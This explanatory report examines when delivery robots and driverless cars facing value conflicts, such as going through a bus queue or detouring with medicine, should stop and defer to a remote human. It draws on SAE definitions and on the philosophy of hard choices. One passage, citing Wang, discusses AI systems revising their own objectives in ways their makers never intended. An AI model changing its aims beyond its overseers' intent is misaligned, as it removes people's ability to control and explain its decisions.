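# When a robot should ask a remote human to decide: value conflicts in delivery robots and self-driving cars

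## Robots that stop and ask a human

Delivery robots carry parcels, groceries and medicines along pavements, and self-driving cars carry passengers and freight on public roads. Neither needs a driver on board, and both can usually run without a person making decisions. Sometimes, though, they face a value conflict, a choice in which each option is better in one important respect and worse in another. For example, a delivery robot may have to choose between delivering promptly and keeping the people on the pavement comfortable. The robot can decide by its own calculation, follow a rule that someone wrote in advance, or stop and let a remote person decide.

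In their 2022 philosophy paper *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss stopping to ask a human only in one parenthesis. In their example, a delivery robot faces a choice it cannot settle, is "paralyzed", and phones its user, who decides. The example comes near the end of an argument that robots lack the authority to settle such choices themselves. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept the phone call as a real option but say it limits where people could use a "fully autonomous" robot, meaning one that directs itself without a human controlling it remotely.

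They don't specify the robot's cargo or street, so suppose it is carrying a customer's medicine and reaches a stretch of pavement narrowed by scaffolding, where people are queuing for a bus. If it goes through slowly, it will arrive on time, but some people in the queue will have to shuffle up or press against the poles. If it takes a detour, it will avoid the queue but deliver the medicine 20 minutes late. It can drive either route without hitting anyone. If it stops to ask which to take, it will block part of the narrowed pavement until it gets an answer.

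Marohn found that pedestrians who met autonomous robots often changed their path more on narrow pavements than on wide ones.

The phone call concerns one decision at one time and place. Philosophers call this a token choice, meaning a single instance of a general type. A policy covers all the choices of a type at once. For example, the company that built the robot might program it never to enter a gap below a certain width, or the customer might tick a box in an app that puts punctuality first. The robot at the scaffolding would then not need to call. A token choice can take into account the details of the occasion, such as the pushchair at the end of the queue, the medicine being delivered and the wet weather. Laitinen and Sahlgren also discuss customizable settings, but they treat them separately from the phone call. Users choose settings beforehand for choices in general, but to make a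 token choice they have to answer while the robot is out on the street.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, between human involvement before and during "runtime", the period in which a robot is operating. With a policy, the human decides before runtime, whereas with deferral the robot leaves a particular choice to a human during runtime and waits for the answer.

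### The people involved

The user is the person the robot acts for, such as the customer waiting for the medicine or the passenger in a driverless taxi. The maker designs the robot and writes the policies it follows. A remote operator works for a company, helping or driving the robot from a distance, and usually isn't the user. A third party is anyone else the choice affects, such as the people in the bus queue or a man in a wheelchair coming the other way who finds a robot standing in the gap.

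The engineering literature uses "user" more broadly. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the source most engineers and regulators use for driving automation terms, includes drivers, passengers, people standing ready to take over, dispatchers and remote assistants among users. The people in the queue fit none of these five categories. The customer in a driverless taxi and the employee who helps it from another city are both users under this definition, but they need separate names here because they may want different things from the same choice, and a call to one does not reach the other.

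Laitinen and Sahlgren's robot calls its user, while driverless taxis in service can call a remote team. *Fleet response* (2024), a blog post by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compares contacting this team for extra help to "phone-a-friend", the quiz-show lifeline. In January 2026, one of Waymo's cars stopped near a school bus in Austin and asked a remote agent in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

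### How a distant human takes part

Someone at a distance can watch the robot, advise it or drive it.

In remote monitoring, the vehicle sends camera pictures, its position or the state of its equipment, and a person watches them. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation in which the human has only an indirect influence on the vehicle. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, argue instead that monitoring is always part of another job, either advising or driving, because people monitor well only when they know what they have to detect or react to. Their view seems more useful for the robot at the scaffolding, because an employee who only sees the queue on a screen has not yet taken part in the choice.

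SAE International's standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that it can continue its trip. In one of the standard's two examples, a car cannot find its way past unannounced roadworks, and a remote human supplies a new path around them. In the other, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all the driving in both cases. The assistant may also give the vehicle new goals or tasks, but SAE International classes choosing its destination or departure time as dispatching.

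In remote driving, the operator directly steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated system. SAE International says that remote driving "is not driving automation".

Whether a remote operator is assisting a vehicle or driving it depends on where the operator's input enters the vehicle's processing, not on the equipment on the operator's desk. Shi and colleagues divide this processing into three stages: sensing what is around the vehicle, planning what to do, and acting through the controls. The operator is assisting if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. They imagine a car that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator with a steering wheel and pedals who steers as though straight over it. This still counts as remote assistance, because the car's software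 uses the steering input only as information that the thing ahead is harmless, and then drives on by itself.

By the same test, a customer who tells the robot by phone to take the detour does not control it directly. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe the case as "real-time remote-control", but in the engineers' terms it is much closer to remote assistance, with the customer in a role that an employee would normally have. The customer's answer changes the robot's plan, and the robot carries the plan out. Shi and colleagues note that in remote assistance the vehicle's system may still check the human's input, replan or override it, so a robot whose customer has said "go through" can still brake when somebody steps out of the queue. They make an exception for advice that sends the vehicle where its own processing would have kept it from going. Its collision avoidance may then no longer be reliable,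 and the person who gave the advice has to keep watching.

Official definitions mostly distinguish advice from control in the same way. The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles provide for a "remote intervention operator", who may do remotely what an operator on board could do but may not drive, according to a guide from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM, 2024). The UK's national standards body, BSI (2023), allows for more recipients of help, defining remote assistance as information or advice to the vehicle, to its occupants "or other road users". An operator who spoke to the bus queue through a loudspeaker on the robot, explained the delay and asked whether people minded would arguably be giving remote assistance under this definition. The conversation would not count under SAE International's definition, which covers only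 help given to the vehicle.

### The safe stop and Level 4

A vehicle that asks a human to decide needs a way to wait for the answer. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle makes a safe stop, which engineers call the minimal-risk condition. SAE International describes it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) uses a slightly broader definition that also covers the risk of "other loss". Its examples of reasons for a safe stop include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, and leaving the conditions that system was designed for.

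AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that publishes guidance on automated vehicles, says that a vehicle in circumstances its system can't handle brings itself to a safe stop, the minimal-risk condition, and can then request remote assistance. Hans and Walter say that remote assistance can start only from a standstill, whereas a remote driver can take over a moving vehicle. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the comparison favors its product. Still, their description of remote assistance fits the robot at the scaffolding well enough, since the robot has to stand still while it waits.

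Where a vehicle stops matters to everyone else on the road. Waymo tells its passengers that a car may pull over or, "if necessary, stop in the road". Under *J3016* either can qualify as a safe stop. A 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society objects that this is too loose. In one of its cases, a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driving system could get that car to the shoulder, so a stop in the live lane with the hazard lights on is all that anyone could expect. In another, a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the same lane may be the best it can do, but the driving system has failed because a working one could have done better. The post proposes separate names for the stop a system can achieve and the stop people should expect of it.

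A pavement has no hard shoulder where a delivery robot can wait out of the way. If the robot stops beside the scaffolding, it won't run into anybody, but people will have to get past it. So a stop can be safe in the engineers' sense and still be a nuisance to third parties.

The safe stop also separates Level 3 from Level 4 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 4, the system does all the driving and, when something goes wrong, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without needing a human to step in. It does so only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers built it, such as a mapped part of a city in fair weather. Level 5 removes that limit. The Stanford post points out that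 if any stop counted as safe, a Level 3 system that merely halts in its lane when the human fails to respond would qualify as Level 4, and there would be no distinction between the two levels.

The definition of Level 4 allows a human to be involved, though people often think it doesn't. A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely without anyone's help, but it may well need help to get going again. The vehicles in SAE International's two examples of remote assistance, the one at the roadworks and the one with the empty bag, are both Level 4. NTSB records that Waymo also classifies the car that asked about the school bus as Level 4.

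SAE International wrote its scale for motor vehicles, which provide "conveyance on public streets, roads, and highways". The scale doesn't strictly apply to the medicine robot, which is the size of a cool box and travels on the pavement. But we can still call the robot autonomous in the Level 4 sense if it can travel its usual streets and come to a safe stop without a human. A robot that meets this standard can still stop at the scaffolding and ask a human what to do.

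When should a robot ask a human, and when should it choose for itself or follow a rule? How much delay does asking cause, how many staff are needed to answer the calls, and how far does asking weaken the claim that the robot runs by itself? What do the people who build, run and use the robot owe to the people in the bus queue, who ordered nothing and will probably never hear that there was a decision to make?

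## How a value conflict differs from uncertainty

A robot that stops at the scaffolding may be stuck for any of five reasons: it lacks a fact, its options are equally good, its instructions contain a vague concept, its options are impossible to compare, or it faces a hard choice. The remote human who takes its call has to do something different in each case.

### Five ways to get stuck

Often the robot lacks a fact. Its cameras don't show whether the gap is wide enough, or nobody has told it whether the customer needs the medicine by eight o'clock or some time this week. Anyone who knows the answer can pass it on. In SAE International's example of the empty bag in the road, the remote assistant only has to look at the bag and has no values to weigh.

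A robot doesn't need help choosing between equally good options. Suppose a lamp post stands in the middle of a wide, empty pavement, and the robot can pass it on either side with the same clearance and in the same time. It can pick a side by any method, and a call would waste the remote human's time.

Vague concepts are harder to handle. Suppose the maker has told the robot to keep off "crowded" pavements, and it reaches one where seven people are queuing. Seven is a borderline crowd, and counting again won't change that. Someone in charge of the rule has to set a threshold, say six people, but they can do this months ahead and apply it to every street.

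Sometimes a robot has to compare options by a standard that doesn't apply to them. For example, a grocery robot that ranks routes by how fresh the food will be on arrival can't rank them that way when it is carrying library books. A human can help by giving the robot another standard, such as arrival time. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, calls the standard for a comparison its "covering consideration". Laitinen and Sahlgren think that cases without one are rare, and that people choosing between delivery routes typically have a standard that applies to both, even if it combines several things and has no name. For the medicine robot, it might be "a good way to make this delivery", which covers both the customer's wait and the comfort of the people on the pavement.

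The remaining cases are hard choices, in which the robot has the facts and a standard that applies to both options, but neither option is better overall and the two aren't equally good. More camera footage won't resolve this, so someone has to decide.

Most value conflicts aren't hard choices. A robot carrying an adrenaline injector to someone with a severe allergic reaction should go through the queue, while one carrying shampoo should take the detour. Promptness and comfort conflict in both cases, but one option is plainly better. Wang (2025) makes the general point in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the difficulty arises between particular options, not between the objectives behind them.

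Philosophers often call such options "incommensurable", but they use the word in two ways. Wang and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* use it to mean that neither option is better and the two aren't equal. Chang, like Laitinen and Sahlgren, uses it to mean only that no common unit measures both options. This report uses that narrower sense from here on. Incommensurable options in this sense can be easy to choose between. For example, an allergic reaction matters more than a jostled queue, even though no common unit measures both.

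### The small-improvement test

A hard choice looks a lot like a tie. Philosophers tell them apart with what Chang calls the small-improvement argument, which goes back at least to the 1950s. To apply it to the medicine robot, we first have to fill in the facts, or the choice might seem hard only because we don't know enough. Suppose the robot is carrying ordinary painkillers to a customer whose back aches and who has none left at home. Eight people are queuing in the rain, and all of them would have to move aside.

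1. Going through the queue is neither better nor worse than a detour that makes the delivery 20 minutes late.
2. A detour that makes it 18 minutes late is better than one that makes it 20 minutes late.
3. The 18-minute detour is still not better than going through.
4. Now suppose that going through and the 20-minute detour were equally good. "Better than" is transitive, and this carries across equality: if X is better than Y, and Y is exactly as good as Z, then X is better than Z. Let X be the 18-minute detour, Y the 20-minute detour and Z going through. It follows that the 18-minute detour is better than going through, which contradicts step 3. So the two original options are not equally good.
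5. Going through is therefore neither better than the 20-minute detour, nor worse, nor equally good.

Kitchen scales show why step 4 works. If two bags of flour balance exactly, adding a spoonful to one tips the scales, so if the spoonful makes no difference, the bags weren't balanced to begin with.

The logic is sound, but steps 1 and 3 are judgments that someone may reject. A person who thinks that saving two minutes settles the choice was facing a tie, or something close to one. Chang advises making the improvement bigger if it is too small to notice, but there is a limit. A one-minute detour would be better than going through, and an hour's detour would be worse, so the hard choices lie somewhere in between.

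Chang's first argument that we aren't simply ignorant of which option is better uses desserts. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so you haven't missed a hidden fact. This argument doesn't apply well to the scaffolding case, because the customer is the authority on the customer's own back but not on what it is like to be pushed against a wet pole.

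Chang's second answer is better. We don't need knowledge to act, only enough confidence given what is at stake. If you're fairly sure you turned off the kitchen light, you don't need to go home and check, but you would want to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in the car. The stakes at the scaffolding are low, so a sensible person who has all the facts and still finds neither route better can reasonably trust that judgment.

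### Parity and its rivals

Philosophers who accept that the test picks out something real disagree about what it is.

Chang proposes a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. She thinks of the difference in value between two options as having a size and a direction. If one option is better, the difference points toward that option. If the options are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference isn't zero, but it doesn't favor either option. Parity tends to occur when options are very different in kind but roughly as good as each other, like an original but badly developed essay and a solid but dull one that both deserve a B.

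Parity isn't transitive. The 20-minute and 18-minute detours are each on a par with going through, but they aren't on a par with each other, since the shorter one is better.

Chang uses what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the chaining argument to argue that the options are comparable. A four-hour detour is clearly worse than going through, so the two are comparable. If the detour is then shortened a minute at a time, surely no single minute can make the options incomparable, so the 20-minute detour must also be comparable with going through. This argument makes comparability plausible, but it is weaker than the small-improvement argument because the same reasoning would imply that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap of sand.

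**Epistemicism.** Epistemicists think that one of the three ordinary relations always holds and we just can't tell which. Wang calls this a minority position and opposes it with Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still be hard. An epistemicist can reply that the student might still not know what those outcomes are worth. But this ignorance would be unusual in the scaffolding case, because no sensor could remove it and no one could name an expert to call.

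**Vagueness.** John Broome thinks that hard choices are borderline cases of "better". In *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares a reddish orange with a strip of colors running from red to purple. The colors at one end are definitely redder than the orange, those at the other end are definitely not, and some in between are borderline. Detours of increasing length would follow the same pattern. On Broome's account, a vague word covers several precise meanings, or "sharpenings", and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On one sharpening of "better", a detour might be better than going through if it takes less than 12 minutes, and on another if it takes less than 25. The 20-minute detour is then neither definitely better nor definitely worse. On this view, steps 1 and 3 of the test are too strong, because they treat it as definite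 that neither option is better.

Broome used to rest much of his case on what he calls the collapsing principle. Roughly, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now concedes that the principle has exceptions, persuaded by an example in which Luke Elson prefers large countries for holidays. Ireland is definitely not large and France is borderline, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is borderline whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large.

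Another of Broome's arguments matters more for robots, because they keep replanning. Suppose the robot turns down an 18-minute detour and decides to go through the gap. By the time it gets there, that detour has closed, so it reconsiders and takes a 20-minute one. Neither decision looks wrong on its own, yet the customer waits 20 minutes when 18 was possible. If "better" is merely vague, one of the decisions was a mistake, because however we make the word precise, either the 18-minute detour was better than going through or going through was better than the 20-minute detour. A mistake is harder to find if going through really is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either detour.

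Chang replies in the same book that stipulation can settle vague cases but not hard ones. Once the maker stipulates that six people make a crowd, no question remains about whether seven do. But if the maker stipulates that a 20-minute detour is "better" than disturbing eight people, we can still ask whether it was right to leave the customer in pain. Chang insists that this remaining question is more than a feeling of unease and that it arises even when the stakes are low, as when a teacher declares one of two very different finger paintings the more beautiful.

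This reply seems right about the scaffolding, though a defender of vagueness could answer that the only question left is whether the stipulation was wise. The dispute matters in practice because a company that draws a reasonable line in advance may have done all there is to do if Broome is right, whereas the substantive question remains open if Chang is right.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from the idea that there is often more than one reasonable way to weigh what matters. Each reasonable weighting produces a ranking of the options that a person may permissibly hold, and one option is better than another only if it ranks higher in all of them.

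Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is reasonable to treat one person moving aside as being as bad as anything from one to four minutes of delay. With eight people in the queue, the rankings look like this:

| One person moving aside equals | Cost of going through | 5-minute detour | 10-minute detour | 18-minute detour | 20-minute detour | 40-minute detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
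| 1 minute | 8 minutes | Detour wins | Through wins | Through wins | Through wins | Through wins |
| 2 minutes | 16 minutes | Detour wins | Detour wins | Through wins | Through wins | Through wins |
| 3 minutes | 24 minutes | Detour wins | Detour wins | Detour wins | Detour wins | Through wins |
| 4 minutes | 32 minutes | Detour wins | Detour wins | Detour wins | Detour wins | Through wins |

The 5-minute detour is better than going through, and the 40-minute detour is worse. The rankings split evenly on whether the 20-minute detour is better than going through. They split the same way when the detour is cut to 18 minutes, even though every ranking puts 18 minutes ahead of 20. This is the pattern in the small-improvement test. The 10-minute detour ranks above going through in three out of four rankings. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when it ranks higher in nearly all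 the permissible rankings, so the 10-minute detour qualifies if three-quarters is enough.

A robot that keeps swapping its plan for an "almost better" one can end up with a worse plan. Suppose there are four routes and three permissible rankings, each listed from best to worst: C, B, A, D; B, A, D, C; and A, D, C, B. B ranks above A in two of the three rankings, C ranks above B in two, and D ranks above C in two. A robot that always switched to the route ranked higher by a majority would go from A to B to C to D, even though A ranks above D in all three.

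Hájek and Rabinowicz built their model for a puzzle about whether a vast population of people with barely tolerable lives could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that the model avoids concluding that the vast population is better only by accepting serious drawbacks. This is no reason to drop it for delivery routes, where it usefully shows how far a choice is from being easy. A supporter of Broome could also use the table, treating each row as one way of making "better" precise. Someone still has to decide which rows belong in the table and rule out any in which the queue counts for nothing, and the customer may not be the best person to do that.

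The remote human's job differs between these accounts. An epistemicist would want the robot to call the best judge available. On Broome's view, the robot needs someone entitled to make "better" more precise, and on Hájek and Rabinowicz's, someone whose weights fall within the reasonable range. Chang thinks people can respond to parity by committing to one of the options. In *Human in the Loop!*, she lets a machine flip a coin to settle uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not a hard choice.

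### Why measuring more doesn't settle it

The table rests on the convenient assumption that each extra minute of delay, and each extra person who moves aside, is as bad as the last. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that values seldom work like this. They distinguish descriptive features, such as minutes, centimeters and numbers of people, from evaluative ones, such as how good or burdensome something is. The evaluative features depend on the descriptive ones, so two situations that match in every descriptive detail must also match in value. But a big descriptive difference can make a small difference in value, and vice versa.

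One reason is diminishing returns. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's example, a first car is very useful to its owner and a tenth adds hardly anything. The same is true of speed for the medicine robot. If the customer isn't due another dose until 8:00, arriving at 7:30 instead of 7:50 is worth very little, although the same 20 minutes would matter a lot to someone in pain.

The value of a whole also isn't always the sum of the values of its parts. A machine missing one essential part may be worthless as a machine even if all the other parts are fine. Likewise, a man in a wheelchair can't get home on a pavement that is clear for 99 meters and blocked for one. A robot that scored each meter separately and added up the results would wrongly rate that pavement 99 percent useful to him.

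The value of extra space also depends on a threshold. Two more centimeters matter a great deal if they make a gap just wide enough for the wheelchair, but once the gap is comfortably wide, another ten centimeters add little.

Context can turn a good feature into a bad one. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of lying, which is usually wrong but may be good play in a bluffing game. Similarly, a robot's warning chirp is helpful on a busy street at noon but a nuisance under a bedroom window at midnight.

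None of these cases involves parity. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that evaluation would be messy even if hard choices didn't exist, so a robot can get an easy choice badly wrong. According to Wang, a self-driving car's planner typically scores each candidate path for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights amount to a defensible ethical judgment. Such a planner could score going through at 20.1 and the detour at 20.0 and treat the difference as real, although Laitinen and Sahlgren consider this kind of precision often imaginary.

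### Everyday driving

The philosopher Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the hard questions about self-driving cars come from ordinary situations such as crosswalks. He considered trolley cases, in which a crash is unavoidable and the car must choose whom to hit, a distraction, though discussions often begin with them. A car with enough control to choose whom to hit can usually avoid the crash. Trolley cases also stipulate the outcomes, while real cars have to act on probabilities. Ordinary situations come up all the time, and unlike one driver's habits, a software setting governs every car that runs it, so a small change can add up to many injuries.

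Trolley cases are also poor examples of hard choices in the philosophers' sense, however dreadful they are. If the car must hit one of two strangers and nothing else distinguishes them, the options may be equally terrible. Slightly reducing the expected harm to one stranger would then settle the choice, as it would in any tie.

Deciding whether to yield is mostly a problem of missing facts rather than conflicting values. Suppose a woman is standing near a crosswalk, looking at her phone, and the car can't tell whether she means to cross. It should stop if she does, but it could drive on if she is just waiting for a friend. Slowing down will probably resolve the uncertainty sooner than a remote operator could. The rule may also be vague, if it says to yield to anyone "waiting to cross". The real value conflict comes earlier, when the maker decides how cautious all its cars should be at all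 crosswalks, since more caution means slower traffic. That may be a hard policy choice, but calling a human about this particular woman wouldn't settle it.

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, and the car can get past only by **crossing a solid line** into the oncoming lane. Crossing is clearly worse than waiting if the van is on a blind bend, but crossing slowly is clearly better if the road is straight and empty for half a mile, because the line is there to prevent head-on crashes and no one is coming. Between these cases, the difficulty is mainly uncertainty about whether something is coming. Even when the road is clear, the car may be stuck because its maker has forbidden it to cross solid lines. It then needs permission from someone with the authority to give it, even though the choice is easy.

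**Double parking** is the best candidate for a hard choice. A driverless taxi has brought a passenger with two heavy suitcases to her door in the rain, and the nearest free space is 150 meters away. If it stops in the traffic lane, she can unload in a minute, but a dozen drivers and a few cyclists will have to wait or squeeze past. Some versions are easy: the taxi should drive on if an ambulance is behind it, and it should let her out on an empty street at night if the law allows it. In some cases between these, the taxi could have all the relevant information about the rain, the suitcases and the traffic, and a reasonable person could still find neither option better, even if the free space were ten meters closer.

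## Who has the authority to settle a hard choice

When the facts are known and neither option is better, the robot still has to act. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that neither the robot nor its maker has the authority to settle the choice, so they propose that the robot call the user. Their argument depends on normative powers, which are abilities to create a new reason or duty by an act of will. If you promise to feed a neighbor's cat, the promise alone gives you a duty you didn't have before. If a committee votes to meet on Mondays, its members acquire a reason to turn up then.

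Chang thinks people can similarly create reasons for themselves in hard choices. Some of our reasons are "given" by the world, such as the customer's aching back or the people getting wet in the queue. When given reasons don't settle which option to choose, a person can create a "will-based" reason by committing to some feature of one option. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, retell Chang's example of being torn between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. If you secretly love sequins, you can decide that this will count, and you then have more reason to join the circus.

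Laitinen and Sahlgren apply this idea to robots. Their argument has five steps:

1. Given reasons don't settle a hard choice. To settle it by commitment, someone has to create a new reason, and that takes a normative power.
2. Robots have no normative powers.
3. A robot's designers can't exercise such a power in advance, on behalf of the people who will use it.
4. Settings that users choose in advance don't settle the matter either, because they leave new hard choices. A robot with orders always to prefer P to R will sooner or later meet R+, a slightly improved R, and its orders don't cover that.
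5. So only a live decision by the user would settle a particular hard choice, and to get one the robot has to call.

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that Chang's theory can do much for robots, because a robot that has to ask a remote human to decide isn't fully autonomous. A reader who cares less about full autonomy could take the same argument as a reason for robots to ask.

### What a commitment adds

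Suppose the customer with the bad back answers the phone while stirring soup. The robot asks whether to go through the queue or around it, and the customer says, "Oh, go around." This hardly looks like an act of will that creates a new reason. Chang calls it drifting, which means choosing an option intentionally without putting yourself behind it. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said in a 2025 talk in Oxford that people drift into relationships this way, ending up with Harry, for example, although he is no better than Tom or Dick.

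A call gives the customer a chance to commit, but the customer may not take it. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) distinguishes between people who consult a chatbot about a hard choice and adopt a reason they find in its text, which makes the reason their own, and people who simply do what the chatbot recommends. Similarly, if the robot mentions that the next dose isn't due until eight, and the customer decides that this is what matters, the customer has made the choice. If the customer says "whatever you think best", the robot still has to choose.

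In *Ruth Chang* (2026), published in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, an interviewer asks Chang roughly why anyone should insist on a commitment when both options are acceptable. Chang answers with the example of well-meaning parents who choose your career, your city and your spouse. None of their choices need be bad, but you end up as the person your parents wanted instead of one you made yourself. This argument is persuasive for careers but much less so for delivery routes, since the time a package of painkillers arrives hardly ever changes who someone becomes.

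There is a better case for the call that doesn't require commitment. A customer who says "go around", even without much thought, has accepted another 20 minutes of waiting and can't fairly complain about it afterwards. Giving consent like this is also an exercise of normative power. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out, against Chang, that people exercise normative powers in easy cases as well as hard ones, as when a meeting votes on something obvious. The first step of their argument may be right about what a commitment requires, but the robot at the scaffolding could proceed with just the permission of the person who will have to wait.

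### Whether a machine could commit

Swanepoel and Corks support the claim that robots lack normative powers by examining how AI systems break ties. Suppose ten neural networks vote on whether a photo shows a dog or a cat, and they split five to five. The system can choose the animal that was more common in its training pictures, or compare how confident the networks were. If that fails, it can use the answer from the network with the lowest index number, or draw a random number. Swanepoel and Corks argue that none of these methods amounts to willing a reason. They contrast this with a human manager choosing between two equally good job candidates, who decides that one candidate's membership of a debating club will be her reason for hiring that person.

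They concede that the debating club may look arbitrary to an observer, and it would certainly look arbitrary to the candidate who didn't get the job. It differs from an index number because the manager has made it something she cares about, but that matters much more to her than to anyone else in the story. They also write about ties throughout, whereas Chang's hard choices are not ties.

A vending machine raises another difficulty. It has no will, yet when it accepts your coin, its owner owes you a chocolate bar, so a machine with no normative powers can evidently exercise somebody else's. The owner decided beforehand what to sell and at what price, so the example doesn't show that machines can commit. But it suggests that whether a human can decide ahead of time matters more than the robot's lack of a will.

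Wang asks whether a machine could make the commitment itself. A system that has recognized a hard choice can defer to a human, pick an option arbitrarily, or resolve the choice itself. Wang defines resolving as moving from no preference to a preference through deliberation, in which the agent reconsiders its aims and comes out slightly different. Sartre's student changes himself in this way if he joins the Free French after thinking it over, but not if he decides by tossing a coin.

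Wang thinks no known technology lets an AI system change its objectives in this way. Some systems do adjust their own reward models, the parts that score outcomes, but only within a framework that humans designed for human purposes. Wang also doubts that we should want systems to have this ability. A system that can revise its aims may do so in ways its makers never intended, and it is hard to allow a little of this without allowing a lot. Its decisions would also be harder to explain, and people may want to make some trade-offs between values themselves, even if machines could make them. Still, Wang sees a reason to try letting machines resolve hard choices if there are cases where neither a human nor a random pick will do. If an AI system could ever be accountable for its choices, which most philosophers doubt, it might have to resolve the hard ones itself.

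The idea of a robot revising its own priorities looks unattractive in the scaffolding case. Suppose the medicine robot deliberated and came to give punctuality more weight than it did that morning. The customer hasn't asked for this change, and the people in the queue would have no reason to defer to it.

### Deciding in advance

Laitinen and Sahlgren compare a designer to someone trying to make a meeting's decision before it has met. Only the chair can run the meeting, and nobody can make its collective decision beforehand. A designer who programs in an answer does exercise power, they say, but of the wrong sort, like an engineer who builds a faulty voting machine that can determine who wins an election by preempting the citizens' votes.

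One objection is that people make binding decisions about the future all the time. A promise made in March can settle what you have to do in June. In a living will, people state which medical treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves, and this can determine whether doctors use a ventilator years later, in a hospital the patient never pictured. Members of a meeting do something similar when they adopt standing orders or authorize the chair to deal with small matters alone.

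This objection works better for users than for designers. Laitinen and Sahlgren are right, in their third step, that a designer can't commit for the customer. A living will is signed by the patient, not by the company that makes the ventilator, and the maker of the medicine robot likewise has no authority to accept 20 minutes of backache on the customer's behalf. But the maker does have authority over its own conduct. If it promises a city that its robots will never enter a gap where people would have to step aside, the robot at the scaffolding has no hard choice to make and no need to call anyone. The company can also tell customers about this limit so that they know what they are buying.

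A setting chosen by the customer may not cover the case at hand. Suppose the customer has chosen a setting that sends the robot on a detour (P) rather than through the group (R) whenever eight people would have to move. Today the same eight people are waiting under an awning, where they are dry and have more room to step back, so going through (R+) is better than in the case the customer had in mind. The customer has never said whether the detour is better than R+, and the two may well be on a par.

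Laitinen and Sahlgren are right that this can happen, but a more precise setting makes it happen less. In the earlier illustration, it was reasonable to treat one person moving aside as equivalent to anywhere from one to four minutes of delay. With eight people in the queue, the choice is hard for any detour between 8 and 32 minutes. If the customer narrows the range to between two and three minutes, the choice is hard only for detours between 16 and 24 minutes. If the customer settles on exactly two and a half minutes, no hard choices remain. A 20-minute detour is then exactly as good as going through, an 18-minute detour is better, and the robot can proceed.

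Hard choices would still arise from things the setting didn't mention, such as the awning or a pushchair, but a live answer has the same weakness. Laitinen and Sahlgren concede that any exercise of a normative power can create new puzzles later, as when someone has made two promises, can keep only one, and finds neither weightier. They also object that a robot with a programmed preference for P doesn't recognize the choice as hard. That objection is fair if the preference came from the designer. But if the customer chose it and meant it, then on Chang's view that commitment removes the difficulty, so the choice is no longer hard for the customer either.

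With these repairs, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Laitinen and Sahlgren draw. Someone with authority over the matter must have decided it, either live or through an earlier instruction that covers the case. The robot has a reason to call when no such instruction exists.

### Stopping for a human

In a published chapter quoted by Wang, Chang concludes that "a machine should halt its processing and await human input" whenever it meets a hard choice. Humans are often already involved in starting or stopping a machine. For example, a person may have to launch an autonomous weapon or be able to abort its strike. Chang would instead involve a person when the reasons don't settle the choice and somebody has to commit to an option.

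The chapter is more open to AI making decisions for people than *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (Chang, 2021). In 2021, Chang proposed that if engineers couldn't build AI that respected human values, AI should make none of our decisions, including whether a car should swerve for a fox at some risk to its passenger. The chapter rejects a ban on machines that decide for people, partly because no government could enforce one everywhere and partly because banks and social media companies already use such machines.

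According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang leads a one-year project to build simplified versions of such systems. In the recruitment strand, the system flags a choice between two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. The committee's answer also shapes the algorithm from then on. A delivery company should be careful about letting customers' answers do the same. A customer who says "go around" on Tuesday, when no dose is due until morning, hasn't decided what the robot should do on Friday. If the robot treats the answer as a new weight in its calculations, it turns a single decision into a policy, possibly without the customer's knowledge.

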